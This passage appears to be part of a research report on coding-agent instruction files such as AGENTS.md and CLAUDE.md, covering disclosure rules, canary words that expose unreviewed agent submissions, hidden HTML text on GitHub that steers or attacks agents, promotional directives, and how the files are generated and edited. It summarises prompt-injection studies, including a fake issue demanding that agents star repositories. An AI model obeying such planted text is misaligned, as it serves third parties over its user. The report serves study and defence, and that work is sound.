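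A single project's rules can also contradict each other. In its March AGENTS.md, systemd gave `Co-developed-by: Claude Opus 4.6` as an example of the disclosure it required. In its contribution guidelines, systemd treats AI tools like any traditional text-processing tool and forbids crediting them in a way that suggests ownership of the contribution. Brauner, who had proposed this policy, said that systemd adopted it well before Kubernetes did, so the two rules may have been in force together. If they were, an agent that copied the AGENTS.md example would have broken the policy.

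### Markers for unreviewed submissions

A rule requiring contributors to disclose AI use depends on their honesty. In 2026, two Linux projects added directives instructing the agent to mark its work in a way that a careless contributor will not notice.

The first was NetworkManager, which manages network connections on Linux. Churchill (2026), in *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys*, reports that maintainer Josephine Pfeiffer added a line to the project's AGENTS.md requiring bots to include the word "biblioklept" (a book thief) in every commit message, merge request description, review reply or other message they write to the project. Automated checks search every submission for the word, which hardly anyone would use when discussing network software.

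The second was systemd, in version 262, released on September 22, 2026. According to Churchill, an agent that changes any source file must also add a line to the top of the README: "Remove this line to confirm you've reviewed this PR before submitting." A contributor who looks through the changes will see the line and delete it, so if it is still there when the pull request arrives, probably nobody looked. *systemd 262 Released with Static PID 1, Intel TDX, TPM Improvements* (Whittaker, 2026) also describes a "canary" in the release, meant to identify AI contributions that no person has properly reviewed. The Russian-language news item *systemd 262* (2026) places the canary in AGENTS.md but says its purpose is correct attribution. The README line is poorly suited to that, because once the contributor deletes it, no sign of the AI remains. The line fits systemd's policy of holding contributors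 responsible whatever tool they used.

Finding a marker tells the maintainers much more than not finding one. If "biblioklept" appears in a merge request, an agent almost certainly wrote the text and the contributor either did not read it closely or did not mind. If the word is missing, there are several possible explanations:

- a person wrote the text;
- the contributor noticed the word and deleted it;
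- the contributor told the agent to leave it out;
- the agent ignored the instruction or never loaded the file.

The last of these was a gap until Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md in September 2026, except in projects whose CLAUDE.md pointed to that file.

A contributor can easily avoid detection by skimming the submission for the marker and deleting it, although Churchill argues that the agent itself has no good option, since following the file exposes it and ignoring the file breaks the project's rules. Deleting systemd's line shows that someone saw the top of the README, but not that they understood the other changes. The markers are best at catching people who submit an agent's work without looking at it. Churchill doesn't report how many submissions they have caught.

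Contributors to Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, had discussed a similar idea a year earlier, in *doc: add AGENTS.md* (2025). l0rinc objected that a language model is just a tool and that nobody credits their editor or a programming textbook. kanzure called a canary clever but agreed with the objection. The objection works better against attribution than against a check for unreviewed work, because a maintainer who doesn't care which tools a contributor used may still want to know whether the contributor has read the code.

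### Limits on what agents may contribute

Some maintainers use the instruction file to limit what agents can contribute. SQLite, a widely used database engine, added an AGENTS.md in May 2026. Willison (2026), in *sqlite AGENTS.md*, presumes that the file is for outsiders who use agents on the code, not for SQLite's own development. The project does not accept code written by agents, but it accepts bug reports from them if the report includes a test case that reproduces the bug. It also welcomes patches that demonstrate a possible fix, which its developers may then reimplement.

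The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, has drafted wording for its projects to copy. The Apache Software Foundation's *AI Agents and AGENTS.md Files (Draft)* is still under review on a legal mailing list and is not yet official guidance. It proposes these rules for agents:

- Write to a branch or a drafts folder, and leave all publishing to a person.
- Do not approve or merge your own work, even with permission to do so.
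- Do not sign off as the contributor or state that the output is original.
- Add `Assisted-by` to the commit if a person decided the substance, or `Generated-by` if the agent did.
- Keep copyright and license notices with the material they cover.
- If you cannot follow a rule, stop and name it.

The first two rules have a legal purpose. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required publishers to label AI-generated text meant to inform the public, unless a person has reviewed it and a named person takes editorial responsibility. According to the draft, a project qualifies for this exemption if it keeps agents from publishing and has a named person approve each text after a genuine review.

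The draft's rules on originality limit an agent to what it can know. It may record which tools it used and report what it found, but it may not write "no third party material" in a commit message, because it has not checked. The rule on notices addresses a mistake that, according to the draft, agents make routinely. When an agent tidies a file or moves a function, it can separate the code from its license notice, and later readers cannot tell that there was one.

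The draft is too confident in stating that telling an agent not to post stops it from posting, while telling a person to review does not. Instruction files are not binding, so a project that needs a guarantee would also have to deny the agent permission to publish.

The Apache Software Foundation also advises projects to delete any rule they will not enforce, because it considers a rule that nobody follows worse than none. The surveys count the rules that projects have written down, so the percentages above do not measure how many maintainers would reject a pull request for breaking one.

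### Popular projects and rules kept elsewhere

More popular repositories are more likely to have a rule on pull requests or AI contributions. Zarzycki specified this hypothesis before fitting the models and tested it on 5,587 repositories, controlling for their language, age and number of statements. The odds of having such a rule were 1.36 times as high (95% interval 1.29 to 1.44) for each standard deviation increase in stars, measured on a logarithmic scale. For example, if 30% of repositories at one level of popularity had such a rule, about 37% would have one a standard deviation higher. The result held in the smaller sample that Sonnet coded, and when Zarzycki left out either of the two largest languages.

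The other results only partly support the natural explanation, which is that popular projects receive more proposals from strangers. Repositories with more merged pull requests had slightly more workflow rules (2.7% more per standard deviation), while those with more human authors had slightly fewer. Workflow rules cover much besides contributions, so these results test the explanation only indirectly. The 1.36 figure also combines ordinary pull-request rules with AI policy, so it cannot show whether popular projects are stricter about AI in particular.

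A smaller study, *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), examined whole projects, not only their instruction files. It audited 50 GitHub repositories, 23,237 pull requests and 19,884 issues. General contribution rules were widespread and instructions for agents were visible, but rules about AI contributions were scattered and uneven. No repository had a project-wide system that specified how risky a change was, what evidence it needed, who was accountable and what had to happen before approval.

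Gao and colleagues then designed a file to fill this gap and tested it with 15 people acting as reviewers. With material prepared according to the file, the reviewers identified the exact risk category of a change in 37 of 38 cases, compared with 15 of 37 without it. This is good evidence that reviewers can find the information when someone sets it out for them, but weaker evidence that they would make better decisions about what to accept.

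Maintainers also put such rules outside instruction files. Kubernetes publishes its AI policy in its contributor guide. Nova, the part of the OpenStack cloud software that manages virtual machines, does so on principle. OpenStack's *Agentic Coding* says that any convention people must follow belongs in documentation written for people, where agents can also find it, and that agent files should be short and point to that documentation. A survey of Nova's AGENTS.md alone would miss most of those conventions. Zarzycki cites several works, including a 2026 study by Hora and Robbes of how contribution guidelines are adapting to generative AI, as evidence that projects increasingly publish AI policies. The share of instruction files that require disclosure in pull requests, 1.2%, is therefore a poor estimate of the share of projects that require it.

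### Who benefits from these rules

Rules about pull requests also help contributors get their changes accepted. SQLite's file, for example, can keep a contributor from having an agent write a patch the project will never merge. If getting the change accepted is part of the task, most of these rules count as task guidance. The main exceptions are rules on attribution and disclosure, and markers such as NetworkManager's, which can only expose the contributor.

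Someone who clones the code for private use gets no such benefit, and a few of the rules would hinder them. According to Churchill, the systemd directive applies whenever an agent changes a source file, even if no one plans to submit the change. A person adapting systemd for their own machine would therefore find a line about reviewing a pull request at the top of their README. Apache's proposed ban on publishing could lead an agent to refuse to release its user's own modified version.

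The count depends heavily on which view is used. If only rules on AI attribution and disclosure serve the maintainers, the census figures for pull requests and commits give a total of at most 293 files (4.5%), because some files may have more than one such rule. If all rules on pull-request descriptions, commit messages and code review serve them, the share is between 26% and 53% of files, depending on how often the three subjects occur together. Neither count includes restrictions outside those subjects, such as a general refusal of agents' code.

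The broader count better reflects the purpose of the rules. Completing a template helps contributors only because the maintainers require it, and they require it because it saves them work. The *AI contribution policy* of Autoware, an open-source project for self-driving vehicles, describes each of its rules as a defense against contributions that take more effort to review than they are worth.

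## Promotional directives and hidden text aimed at agents

None of the surveys described so far reports how many instruction files contain promotional directives, such as the imaginary Tidemark file's request to add "Made with Tidemark" to other people's READMEs. A few real examples exist, and the closest count comes from a study of hidden text elsewhere on GitHub.

### Where a promotional line would end up

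None of the 16 categories in *Agent READMEs* covers promotion, and neither do the 61 narrower labels that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues built them from. They would probably have put the Tidemark line under Documentation and References, a category found in 26.8% of their files that also includes ordinary links to manuals.

Jiang and Nam might have coded the line as communication, or as formatting, which covers required templates and references. It could also have ended up as "No Code", the label they used for section headings and for any line that their model labeled differently in each of three passes. An unusual directive that fits no category well is more likely than most to get three different labels. None of the 16 categories that Shanto and colleagues used covers promotion either.

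Zarzycki reports no figure for promotion in the census, the largest survey of contents. None of the paper's subject areas concerns promotion, and neither do its detailed categories for pull requests, commits, tests and code review. The paper does not list all 57 specific subjects, so the accompanying dataset, which does, could include a category for promotion. The closest published figure is the 61 files that require commit messages to credit the AI tool. Projects that require this credit probably want to know which tool a contributor used, although the Kubernetes steering committee regarded such credits as potential advertising.

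In Zarzycki's test of the subject list, a tiny share of statements fell under "other". This is only weak evidence that promotion is rare, because a model that has to choose a subject will usually find one that roughly fits. It could put the Tidemark line under a subject about documentation, for example.

### How Nakibly and Babo searched for hidden text

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, along with the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories. They looked for text that addresses an AI agent but that GitHub does not display to people. Nearly all of it was in HTML comments, which do not appear on the displayed page but are in the raw text that an agent may download.

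About two-thirds of the material, 95.1 million items, is every public issue and pull request created between June and September 2026. The rest comes from GH Archive, a public log of GitHub activity. The log goes back further and includes comments, but in August 2026 it held only about 2% of the issues that Nakibly and Babo collected directly.

They narrowed the material down in five steps:

| Step | Items left |
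|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Detect hidden text and discard routine software markers | 4,902,477 |
| Screen with a fast OpenAI model | 34,448 |
| Check again with a stronger OpenAI model | 13,141 |
| Discard items whose hidden text all came from a template | 5,251 |
| Review every remaining item by hand | 2,281 |

The first model had instructions to flag anything doubtful. The second also received the repository's name, which helps identify projects that collect examples of attacks for research.

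Searching for hidden text avoids a problem with keyword searches, which can return mostly false alarms. Nakibly and Babo first searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 suspicious phrases. After they removed the output of review tools and text by repository owners, 123 candidates remained, and 116 of these were false alarms. Many came from people discussing or testing attacks on agents, which programmers often do.

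The template check made the largest correction. A project can supply a form that GitHub copies into every new issue or pull request, often with guidance for contributors in HTML comments. If the form tells agents to identify themselves, that instruction appears in every pull request, and a model that sees only the hidden text will take each contributor for its author. Nakibly and Babo therefore fetched every version of the projects' templates since August 2025 and compared them with the hidden passages. Two texts matched in any of these cases:

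- they were the same apart from capitals, punctuation and spacing;
- one contained the other, and the shorter was at least half as long as the longer;
- the words they shared made up at least 85% of all the different words in the two.

This check removed 7,890 (60%) of the 13,141 items that both models had accepted. Without it, most of the apparent findings would have been attributed to the wrong author.

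If a project advertised itself in its pull request template, the check would normally exclude the items containing the advertisement, so the count would miss that promotion. A template would be an effective place to advertise, since every contributor's agent that fills it in would read the advertisement.

The manual review removed more than half of the remaining items. It discarded 1,901 false positives and owners' tests of their own agents, 1,028 markers that only conventional software read or that had no identifiable reader, and 41 security tests and attacks on other kinds of software. Many of the models' labels were wrong. Of the 2,462 items they had labeled as text that steers what an agent writes, the category that includes promotion, only 315 (13%) kept that label after the review. A survey that relied on a model alone to find promotion in instruction files could be wrong by a similar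 margin.

### What the hidden text was for

Nakibly and Babo sorted the 2,281 findings, which came from 435 repositories, into four uses:

| Use | Findings | Share | Repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects coordinating their own agents | 1,519 | 67% | 178 |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | 156 |
| Restricting agents or making them identify themselves | 345 | 15% | 96 |
| Attacks on other people's agents | 43 | 2% | 32 |

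In the largest group, coordination, one of a project's agents might post a hidden note claiming an issue so that the others leave it alone. Five projects account for 56% of these findings. Steering appears in almost as many repositories as coordination. Repository counts are the better comparison with surveys of instruction files, which mostly count the projects or files that contain a kind of text. The restrictions mainly keep agents out of sections that a person is supposed to fill in, though a few are traps, like the markers for unreviewed submissions in NetworkManager and systemd.

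About 22 of the 374 steering findings (6%) are what Nakibly and Babo call growth hacking, which is using agents to promote a project. That is about one in every 6.5 million items. About 40% of the findings configure a team's own AI reviewer, including 43 that only ask for reviews in Japanese. Another 11% are plans written for an agent and hidden from human reviewers.

Nakibly and Babo define an attack by its victim, not its purpose, so their attack category includes some promotion. One account posted the same issue in eleven of its own repositories, requiring any agent that took on the work to first star all the account's repositories. This counts as promotion here because stars make a project look popular. Counting these eleven issues as promotion would raise the total from about 22 to about 33.

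The READMEs are more like instruction files, because a project's maintainers write them and visitors' agents read them. Nakibly and Babo found hidden text in 102,355 of the two million. A Claude model flagged 1,864 repositories, and 107 remained after the manual review: 80 with steering, 23 with restrictions and 4 with attacks. Nakibly and Babo do not report how much of the steering is promotion, so outside the attack category, at most 80 repositories (0.004%) could contain promotion. The number is lower because the only steering in at least one of the 80 is an instruction for language models to praise every commit by a particular contributor.

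They also scanned 250,000 READMEs from repositories created during one week in October 2026, with no minimum number of stars. Steering text appeared in 19 of them, nearly twice the rate among the popular repositories. But those 19 contained only nine different passages, and the sample included forks, so some of the difference may come from copying.

### Promotion or help?

screenpipe is a program that records what its users see, hear and do on their computers so that they can search it later. Hidden text in one of its pull requests told AI agents to add its header to every source file they created or edited, "even outside screenpipe repo". Nakibly and Babo describe the header as promotional. It would do nothing for someone working on an unrelated program, whose files would carry another product's name.

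The *CLAUDE.md* file in dosk openly sets a similar rule. It requires a two-line comment at the top of every source file in the project, whose components still have screenpipe in their names. The first line gives the product's name and a short description, and the second tells AI agents to add the header to every source file they create or edit. Within the project, the first line is as ordinary as a copyright notice, and *CLAUDE.md* does not ask agents to add the header elsewhere. The second line is more troublesome because it stays in the code when someone copies a file into another project, where an agent could read it and start labelling that project's files too.

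The dosk rule also suggests how the hidden text got into screenpipe's pull request. If screenpipe had a similar rule, an agent could have applied it too literally and put the header on the description of its own changes. The hidden text would then be a by-product of an instruction file, and nobody would have meant to hide it. This is a guess based on the similar wording.

Vike, a framework for building websites, is harder to classify. Its README tells agents to load the project's documentation, and Nakibly and Babo mention this alongside screenpipe as growth hacking. According to Vike's *AI* page, most models know the framework well but can make mistakes with its advanced features, so the page recommends sending the agent to an index of the documentation. Vike also automatically adds a skill file to make agents aware of that index. This could help Vike keep its users, but it also helps them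 get working code. Most people who had chosen Vike would probably want their agents to have the documentation, so the instruction is closer to task guidance than to advertising. If the 22 findings include similar cases, fewer than 22 are clear advertisements.

Other projects ask users to add the instructions themselves. Vespa's *Getting help from AI* gives users of its Python library a block to paste into their CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. The block tells the agent to prefer the Markdown version of the library's documentation, which is easier for a model to read. Users can see the text and decide whether to include it. If they do, a survey would find a vendor's wording in a repository that the vendor does not run.

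Documentation sites can address agents without involving the user. According to ScyllaDB's *AI visibility*, the database company's documentation theme adds a "visually hidden directive" to every page. The directive is one of several features meant to help agents find, fetch and cite the documentation. Fetching the right page helps the person who asked the question, and a citation lets them check the answer, but the citation also shows them the company's name.

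Companies have an interest in what agents recommend, and some are adapting their documentation with that in mind. In a conference talk on the subject, summarized in AI Engineer (2026), the speaker recommended a short, handwritten index for language models. In the speaker's team's tests, about 40 useful lines worked better than 1,000 lines of noise. The speaker presented the system as documentation infrastructure and did not promise that it would make models recommend a product more often. Following the advice would improve an agent's answers whatever the motive, so the text of such an index may not reveal whether its author wanted to help users or attract customers.

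### Why the rates do not carry over to instruction files

Nakibly and Babo counted only hidden text, and they list agent instruction files among the places they did not cover. Someone writing an instruction file has little need to hide anything, because the file exists to instruct agents and the person running the agent may never open it. A search for hidden text would have missed the dosk rule, which is in plain view. Hiding text in a CLAUDE.md could defeat its purpose, because Claude Code removes block-level HTML comments before the model sees the file.

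The true rate could be higher than in READMEs because a directive to an agent looks normal in an instruction file, whereas hidden instructions in a README look suspicious to anyone who finds them. It could also be lower, because a library's own AGENTS.md mainly reaches people working on the library, and those who only use it have their own instruction files. A maintainer could advertise to users more effectively through documentation, a skill or a block that a tool writes into the user's file. Root instruction files may therefore contain little promotion even if projects promote themselves to agents in other ways.

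Evidence from the wider web is limited in a different way, because one site can repeat the same instruction on many pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and some smaller sources and confirmed about 15,300 instructions to AI systems. About 1,500 (10%) tried to manipulate someone's reputation. One common template told the AI to send users to a particular website, and another asked it to cite the page as the authoritative source on its subject. These two templates account for 1,803 instructions, but each appeared on a single host. Counting pages would therefore make promotion look far more widespread than counting site owners.

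Khodayari and colleagues found their candidates by searching for 3,963 phrases typical of attempts to override a model's instructions. This search would have missed a polite request to mention a product. Promotion in an instruction file is likely to be phrased as such a request, because the agent already treats the file as guidance and the author has nothing to override.

There is also no direct evidence on whether agents obey promotional lines in instruction files. Nakibly and Babo tested only the 43 attacks, replaying them to five models that were not connected to any live system. Four of the models never carried out an attack, and the fifth, a small, fast one, carried out eight. The attacks came from issues and pull requests, which a careful model could reasonably treat as untrusted. In Xu and Wu's experiment with instruction files, agents followed the file's conventions in about 90% of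 choices, even when the existing code did something else. An agent may therefore be more likely to add a project's header if a line in AGENTS.md calls for it than if a comment in an issue does, unless it recognizes that the line does not serve its user.

No newer study seems to count how often promotion occurs. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026), a study of the SKILL.md files that contain agent skills, found that 8.0% give information about related skills. That category would include both a publisher's recommendations of its other products and neutral cross-references, so the figure does not measure promotion. The Vike, Vespa and ScyllaDB pages show that the practice exists in package documentation, but not how common it is.

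### How common promotion could still be

A small calculation shows how much uncertainty the missing data leaves. Zarzycki compared the census with 324 files that people had labelled by hand for *Agent READMEs*. Suppose coders went back to those files to look for promotional directives and found none. Nobody has reported doing this, so the result is hypothetical.

If a share p of all files contains promotion, the chance that one randomly chosen file has none is 1 − p, and the chance that n files all have none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest share that is still reasonably compatible with finding none is the one that makes this chance 5%:

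(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For a small p, the solution is close to 3/n, so the method is called the rule of three. With 324 files, p is 3/324, or about 0.9%. Sharma found 719,000 repositories with a root AGENTS.md. If the sample were representative of them, roughly 6,700 could contain promotion without contradicting the result.

A larger sample would lower the limit:

| Files read, none with promotion | Upper limit | Out of 719,000 repositories |
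|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 21,600 |
| 324 | 0.9% | 6,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2,200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 720 |

These are upper limits, not estimates. If steering text were as rare in instruction files as hidden steering text is in the popular READMEs, about 29 of the 719,000 repositories would contain it. Nothing published shows whether the real number is closer to 29 or to 6,700, or even whether it lies between them.

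The 0.9% limit also depends on two generous assumptions: that the sample represents the 719,000 repositories, and that coders notice every promotional line. The 324 files came from projects with at least five stars that had already received a pull request from an agent, so they provide little evidence about obscure projects or those that agents have never contributed to. If coders missed half of the files that had a promotional line, the limit would double to about 1.9%, or 13,300 repositories. Finding one example would also raise the limit, from 0.9% to about 1.5%.

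A language model could read thousands of files cheaply. Zarzycki spent less than $200 on extracting and labelling the statements for the whole census. But promotion is so rare that even an accurate model would produce mostly false alarms. If 3 of 3,000 files contained promotion, and the model found all three but also wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would return about 33 files, about 30 of them mistakes. A person would therefore have to read every flagged passage, as Nakibly and Babo did. That person would also need a rule for cases such as Vike's, because with so few examples, one decision about what counts as promotion could change the result by a third.

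## Generated, copied and agent-written text

Vespa's Python library provides a ready-made block of instructions that users can paste into CLAUDE.md. Text in an instruction file can also come from an agent that drafts the file on command, a framework that inserts a passage, a maintainer who copies from another project, or an agent that edits the file during other work. All of these can leave traces in the text or the project's history, and the census counted these traces.

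### The traces that each route leaves

Claude Code and Codex both have an `/init` command that drafts an instruction file. According to Anthropic, Claude Code analyzes the code and writes a CLAUDE.md with the build commands, test instructions and conventions it finds. If the project already has a CLAUDE.md, it suggests improvements instead. kau.sh's *Build your own /init command* describes the command as just a strong prompt that users can replace with their own.

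Claude Code's drafts tend to begin with the same sentence, which starts "This file provides guidance to Claude Code" in an example from Real Python, a programming tutorial site. Zarzycki searched for that sentence, for versions naming another agent, and for the set of headings that Codex's command produces. A match, or generator signature, shows little about the rest of the file, because a maintainer can rewrite everything below the first sentence. A generated file may also lack a signature, either because a maintainer deleted that sentence and kept the draft or because the draft came from a home-made `/init` prompt.

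Frameworks and tools that write into instruction files usually mark the start and end of their text so they can find it again. Zarzycki used these markers to detect the inserted blocks.

To measure copying, the census counts a paragraph as shared if it has at least 80 characters and appears word for word in the files of at least three owners. It excludes generator sentences and license text. This rule misses paragraphs that only two owners share, and it cannot show who copied from whom, since all the owners may have taken the text from the same blog post.

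The last sign of an agent's involvement is in the project's commit history. A commit is AI-marked if its message or author address contains a coding agent's signature, usually a "Co-authored-by" line at the end of the message. The mark shows that an agent took part, but not which words it wrote. The agent may have written the whole file or only committed one that a person had typed.

### How common the traces are

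| Trace | Instruction sets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Generator signature | 948 of 5,998 | 15.8% |
| Tool-inserted block | 93 of 5,998 | 1.6% |
| Paragraph shared with at least two other owners | about 200 of 5,998 | 3.4% |
| Whole file nearly identical to another owner's | 60 of 5,998 | 1.0% |
| Any trace in the text | 1,166 of 5,998 | 19.4% |
| Creation in an AI-marked commit | 1,054 of 5,942 | 17.7% |
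| Any trace in the text, or AI-marked creation | 1,967 of 5,942 | 33.1% |

The totals differ because 56 instruction sets have no file history of their own.

The shares of instruction sets with signatures, tool blocks, shared paragraphs and AI-marked creation add up to 38.5%, more than the 33.1% that have any trace, because one file can have several. For example, if an agent runs `/init` and commits the result, the file gets both a generator signature and an AI-marked creation. About half of the instruction sets with a shared paragraph also have a signature or a tool's block.

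Few instruction sets have both a trace in the text and an AI-marked creation commit. Of the 1,967 with either, 1,054 have an AI-marked creation, which leaves 913 with only a text trace. So at most 253 of the 1,166 with a text trace also have an AI-marked creation. Even if all 253 had a generator signature, nearly three-quarters of the 948 instruction sets with signatures would have no AI mark on the commit that created them. Some maintainers may have copied the opening sentence from elsewhere or run `/init` later. But for most of these files, it is more likely that an agent drafted the text and a person committed it, or that the agent committed it without a mark, so commit marks miss a lot of drafting by agents.

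For the same reason, humans may not have written the two-thirds of instruction sets in which the census found no traces. Zarzycki presents the traces as signs of reuse or assistance and does not classify whole files as human-written or machine-written. Most of the signature matches also come from one product, Claude Code, whose opening sentence appears unchanged in 692 instruction sets. Codex's headings appear in 146, and other tools leave no signature that the census could search for.

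Generator signatures are less common in more popular projects, appearing in 17.1% of instruction sets in the lowest star tier and 9.4% in the highest. In every tier, text shared between projects is less common than signatures. Only 104 instruction sets (1.7%) have a shared paragraph but no signature or tool's block, and 32 contain the same list of behavioral guidelines for coding agents.

### A worked example: the Next.js block

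The most common tool-inserted block in the census comes from Next.js, Vercel's framework for building websites. It appears in 44 of the 93 instruction sets that have such a block. The other blocks come from Turborepo, Nx, Laravel Boost and the issue tracker beads.

The block is headed "This is NOT the Next.js you know". In it, Vercel warns agents that the installed version may differ from what they learned in training. It tells them to read the relevant guide in the framework's bundled documentation before writing any code, and to heed deprecation notices. Vercel also explains that the development server writes the block and restores it if someone removes it, so committing it avoids a recurring uncommitted change.

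As Next.js explains in its post on version 16.3, `next dev`, which starts the development server, inserts the block when it detects a coding agent. It leaves the rest of AGENTS.md unchanged. Developers can turn this off with `agentRules: false`, but the block does not mention this option.

Vercel's staff wrote the text, and a program inserted it into the file on a developer's computer. The project's history records only who committed the change. If an agent that signs its work committed it, the commit is marked as AI even though the agent wrote none of the text.

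Vercel can also revise the text later. The development server originally left an agent-rules block unchanged once it was in place, but Next.js' *Refresh outdated agent-rules blocks on next dev and codemod upgrade* describes a change that makes the server replace outdated text. An upgrade can therefore alter a project's instructions, although the developer still sees the new text before committing it.

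The wording went through several versions. Next.js' *Improve agents-md prompt to force doc retrieval* reports a test in which agents had to log every request, which in Next.js 16 calls for a file named `proxy.ts`. With a mild instruction to prefer the documentation, agents never passed. "CRITICAL: MUST read docs" raised the pass rate to between 20% and 40%. When Vercel's developers told agents that what they remembered was wrong, all six runs passed. A later version, in Next.js 16.2, had the calmer heading "ALWAYS read docs before coding". Six runs of one task are weak evidence for any particular phrase, but the test shows that Vercel wanted the wording to make agents read the documentation instead of relying on memory.

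Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* gives results from a larger set of tasks:

| What the agent had | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| Documentation as a skill | 53% |
| The skill, with an instruction to use it | 79% |
| An index of the documentation in AGENTS.md | 100% |

Agents did not use the skill in 56% of cases, whereas text in AGENTS.md is always in the prompt. Vercel tested agents on features missing from the models' training data, where documentation should help most. Its index was an 8-kilobyte list of files, much longer than the current block. An ordinary project will probably gain less than 47 percentage points.

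For a project that already uses Next.js, the block is mainly task guidance. Someone adapting a private copy of the project would want it too, since it helps the agent write code that works with the installed version. Vercel benefits because outdated code from agents reflects badly on the framework, but any good manual benefits its publisher this way. The block contains no instruction to recommend Next.js or add it to other projects, so it is not a promotional directive. The final paragraph favors Vercel most, because it discourages removal and omits the way to opt out.

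A second block from Vercel is harder to classify because it serves the maintainers of Next.js rather than those of the repository whose file contains it. According to the Next.js guide for coding agents, a project's owner can turn on an experimental feature that has agents note crashes, wrong behavior and unclear documentation in Next.js while they do the user's task. Before its final response, the agent prepares anonymized reports and opens them as forms in the user's browser. Nothing leaves the computer until the user presses the send button. Users may eventually get fixes from these reports, but the immediate benefit goes to Vercel.

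The Next.js blocks barely affect the census, where they appear in 0.7% of instruction sets. They could matter more elsewhere on GitHub, because the command that sets up a new Next.js project now also creates the agent files. Some of the 719,000 repositories with a root AGENTS.md may have one that contains only Vercel's text, but nobody has published a count.

### Edits by coding agents

Agents also edit existing instruction files. In the census, 24.5% of the 106,279 commits that touched these files are AI-marked, and 41.7% of instruction sets have at least one such commit. The commit that created the file is AI-marked for 22.7% of CLAUDE.md files and 13.5% of AGENTS.md files.

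Sharma examined the 52 projects among the 100 most-starred repositories that had an instruction file. Agents wrote at least 393 of the 2,573 commits to those files, or 15.3%, and 33 of the projects had at least one. In August 2026, for example, the account claude[bot] edited the CLAUDE.md of Electron, a toolkit for desktop applications. One project, garrytan/gstack, accounts for 101 of the 393 commits, so Sharma also calculated the share without it:

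| Period | AI-written share of commits, without gstack |
|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 6% |
| January to September 2026, by quarter | 8–12% |
| October 1 to November 27, 2026 | 22% |

These figures are lower bounds, because agents often leave no mark. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) report that more than 40% of projects with signs of agent use had no such signs in their commits. Some of those projects may hardly use agents. In others, developers commit the agent's work themselves, turn off its signature in the settings, or use the instruction file to forbid signing.

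The counts also overrepresent Claude, because Claude Code signs its commits by default and some other agents do not. Of the 292 AI-written commits outside gstack, 196 name Claude and 71 came from Copilot. In the census, 88.0% of repositories with any recent AI-marked commit have a Claude mark. In October 2025, a search by Robbes and colleagues returned about 2.7 million matches for the address in Claude Code's commit signature and 305 for Codex's address. The search for branch names beginning with `codex/` returned 2.1 million matches, because Codex's work was marked in pull requests instead of commits.

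The marked share would also rise if developers switched from an agent that does not sign its work to Claude Code, even if agents wrote no more of the text than before. The rise from 6% to 22% within a year is probably too steep for such switching to explain fully, but the true share in either period could be much higher than the marked share.

Zarzycki found that repositories with a larger share of AI-marked commits had slightly fewer rules about the agent's own conduct and slightly fewer prohibitions, about 2% fewer of each per standard deviation increase in that share. Zarzycki had expected more of both. Visible use of agents is therefore a poor predictor of how strictly a project instructs them.

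### How often the files change

*GHAgentFiles*, by Cardoen, Mens and Decan, has the largest collection of file histories. They searched 165,281 active repositories that were at least a year old and had 300 or more commits, and found files for coding agents in 27,717 of them. The dataset has 142,294 file histories with 401,873 revisions up to July 1, 2026. About half of the histories, 72,100, belong to instruction files. The rest belong to skills and definitions of subagents, which are specialized agents that a main agent can call.

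The dataset includes deleted files and tracks renamed ones, so it covers histories that the census leaves out. About 19% of the instruction files that had ever existed in these repositories were gone by July 2026.

Published figures on maintenance seem to disagree:

| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zarzycki | instruction sets with more than one commit | 81.8% |
| Mohsenimofidi and colleagues | AGENTS.md files that had never changed | about half |
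| Shanto and colleagues | files with only one recorded modification | 40.4% |
| Cardoen and colleagues | average revisions per instruction file, including the first | 3.3 |

The last figure follows from their totals, and the same division for the census gives roughly 13 commits per file.

Shanto and colleagues looked for changes to 448 instruction files in 943 agent pull requests from AIDev, not in the files' complete histories. If a maintainer edited a file twenty times directly and an agent's pull request changed it once, that file would have one recorded modification. The 40.4% therefore does not mean that four in ten files stayed unchanged. Other results from the same data, such as a median of one author per file, describe changes in agents' pull requests and may not hold for maintainers' own edits.

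The census differs from the work of Mohsenimofidi and colleagues partly because its files had up to a year longer to change. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues examined AGENTS.md files in late 2025, when the format was only months old. The census files also belong to popular, active projects.

Cardoen and colleagues include less prominent projects, files in subfolders and separate Cursor rules, many of which may need little attention. They also follow only the main line of each project's history, so a merged branch with several edits can count as one revision. The census result also depends on the unit counted. When counted separately, 80.0% of AGENTS.md files and 67.7% of CLAUDE.md files had changed. Many CLAUDE.md files only point to AGENTS.md, so they seldom need to change.

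Generated drafts seem about as likely to be edited as other files. Of the instruction sets with a generator signature, 82.4% changed after creation, compared with 81.7% of the rest. Neither figure accounts for age, and fixing a single typo counts as a change.

### Why the files grow

Most changes add text. The pull requests that Shanto and colleagues examined added 4,297 headings and deleted 1,099. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked individual instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories drawn from the list used for *Agent READMEs*. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled on average over its lifetime, with a net gain of 4.7 per commit, excluding mass rewrites. The median file ended with 39 instructions.

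Maintainers rarely remove instructions one at a time. Of the instructions that disappeared, 67.2% did so in commits that removed at least three-quarters of a file's instructions. Chakrabarti aligned 52 files on their first such rewrite and found that the median number of instructions rose by 2.8% per commit before the rewrite, fell by 73.1% in it, and rose by 4.8% per commit afterwards.

Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why they added an instruction. Adding a line is easy, but deleting one safely requires knowing what problem it solved. Testing can't easily replace that knowledge, because two instructions may cover the same problem, in which case removing only one does no harm but removing both does. With *n* instructions there are 2ⁿ combinations to test, or 1,024 for ten instructions.

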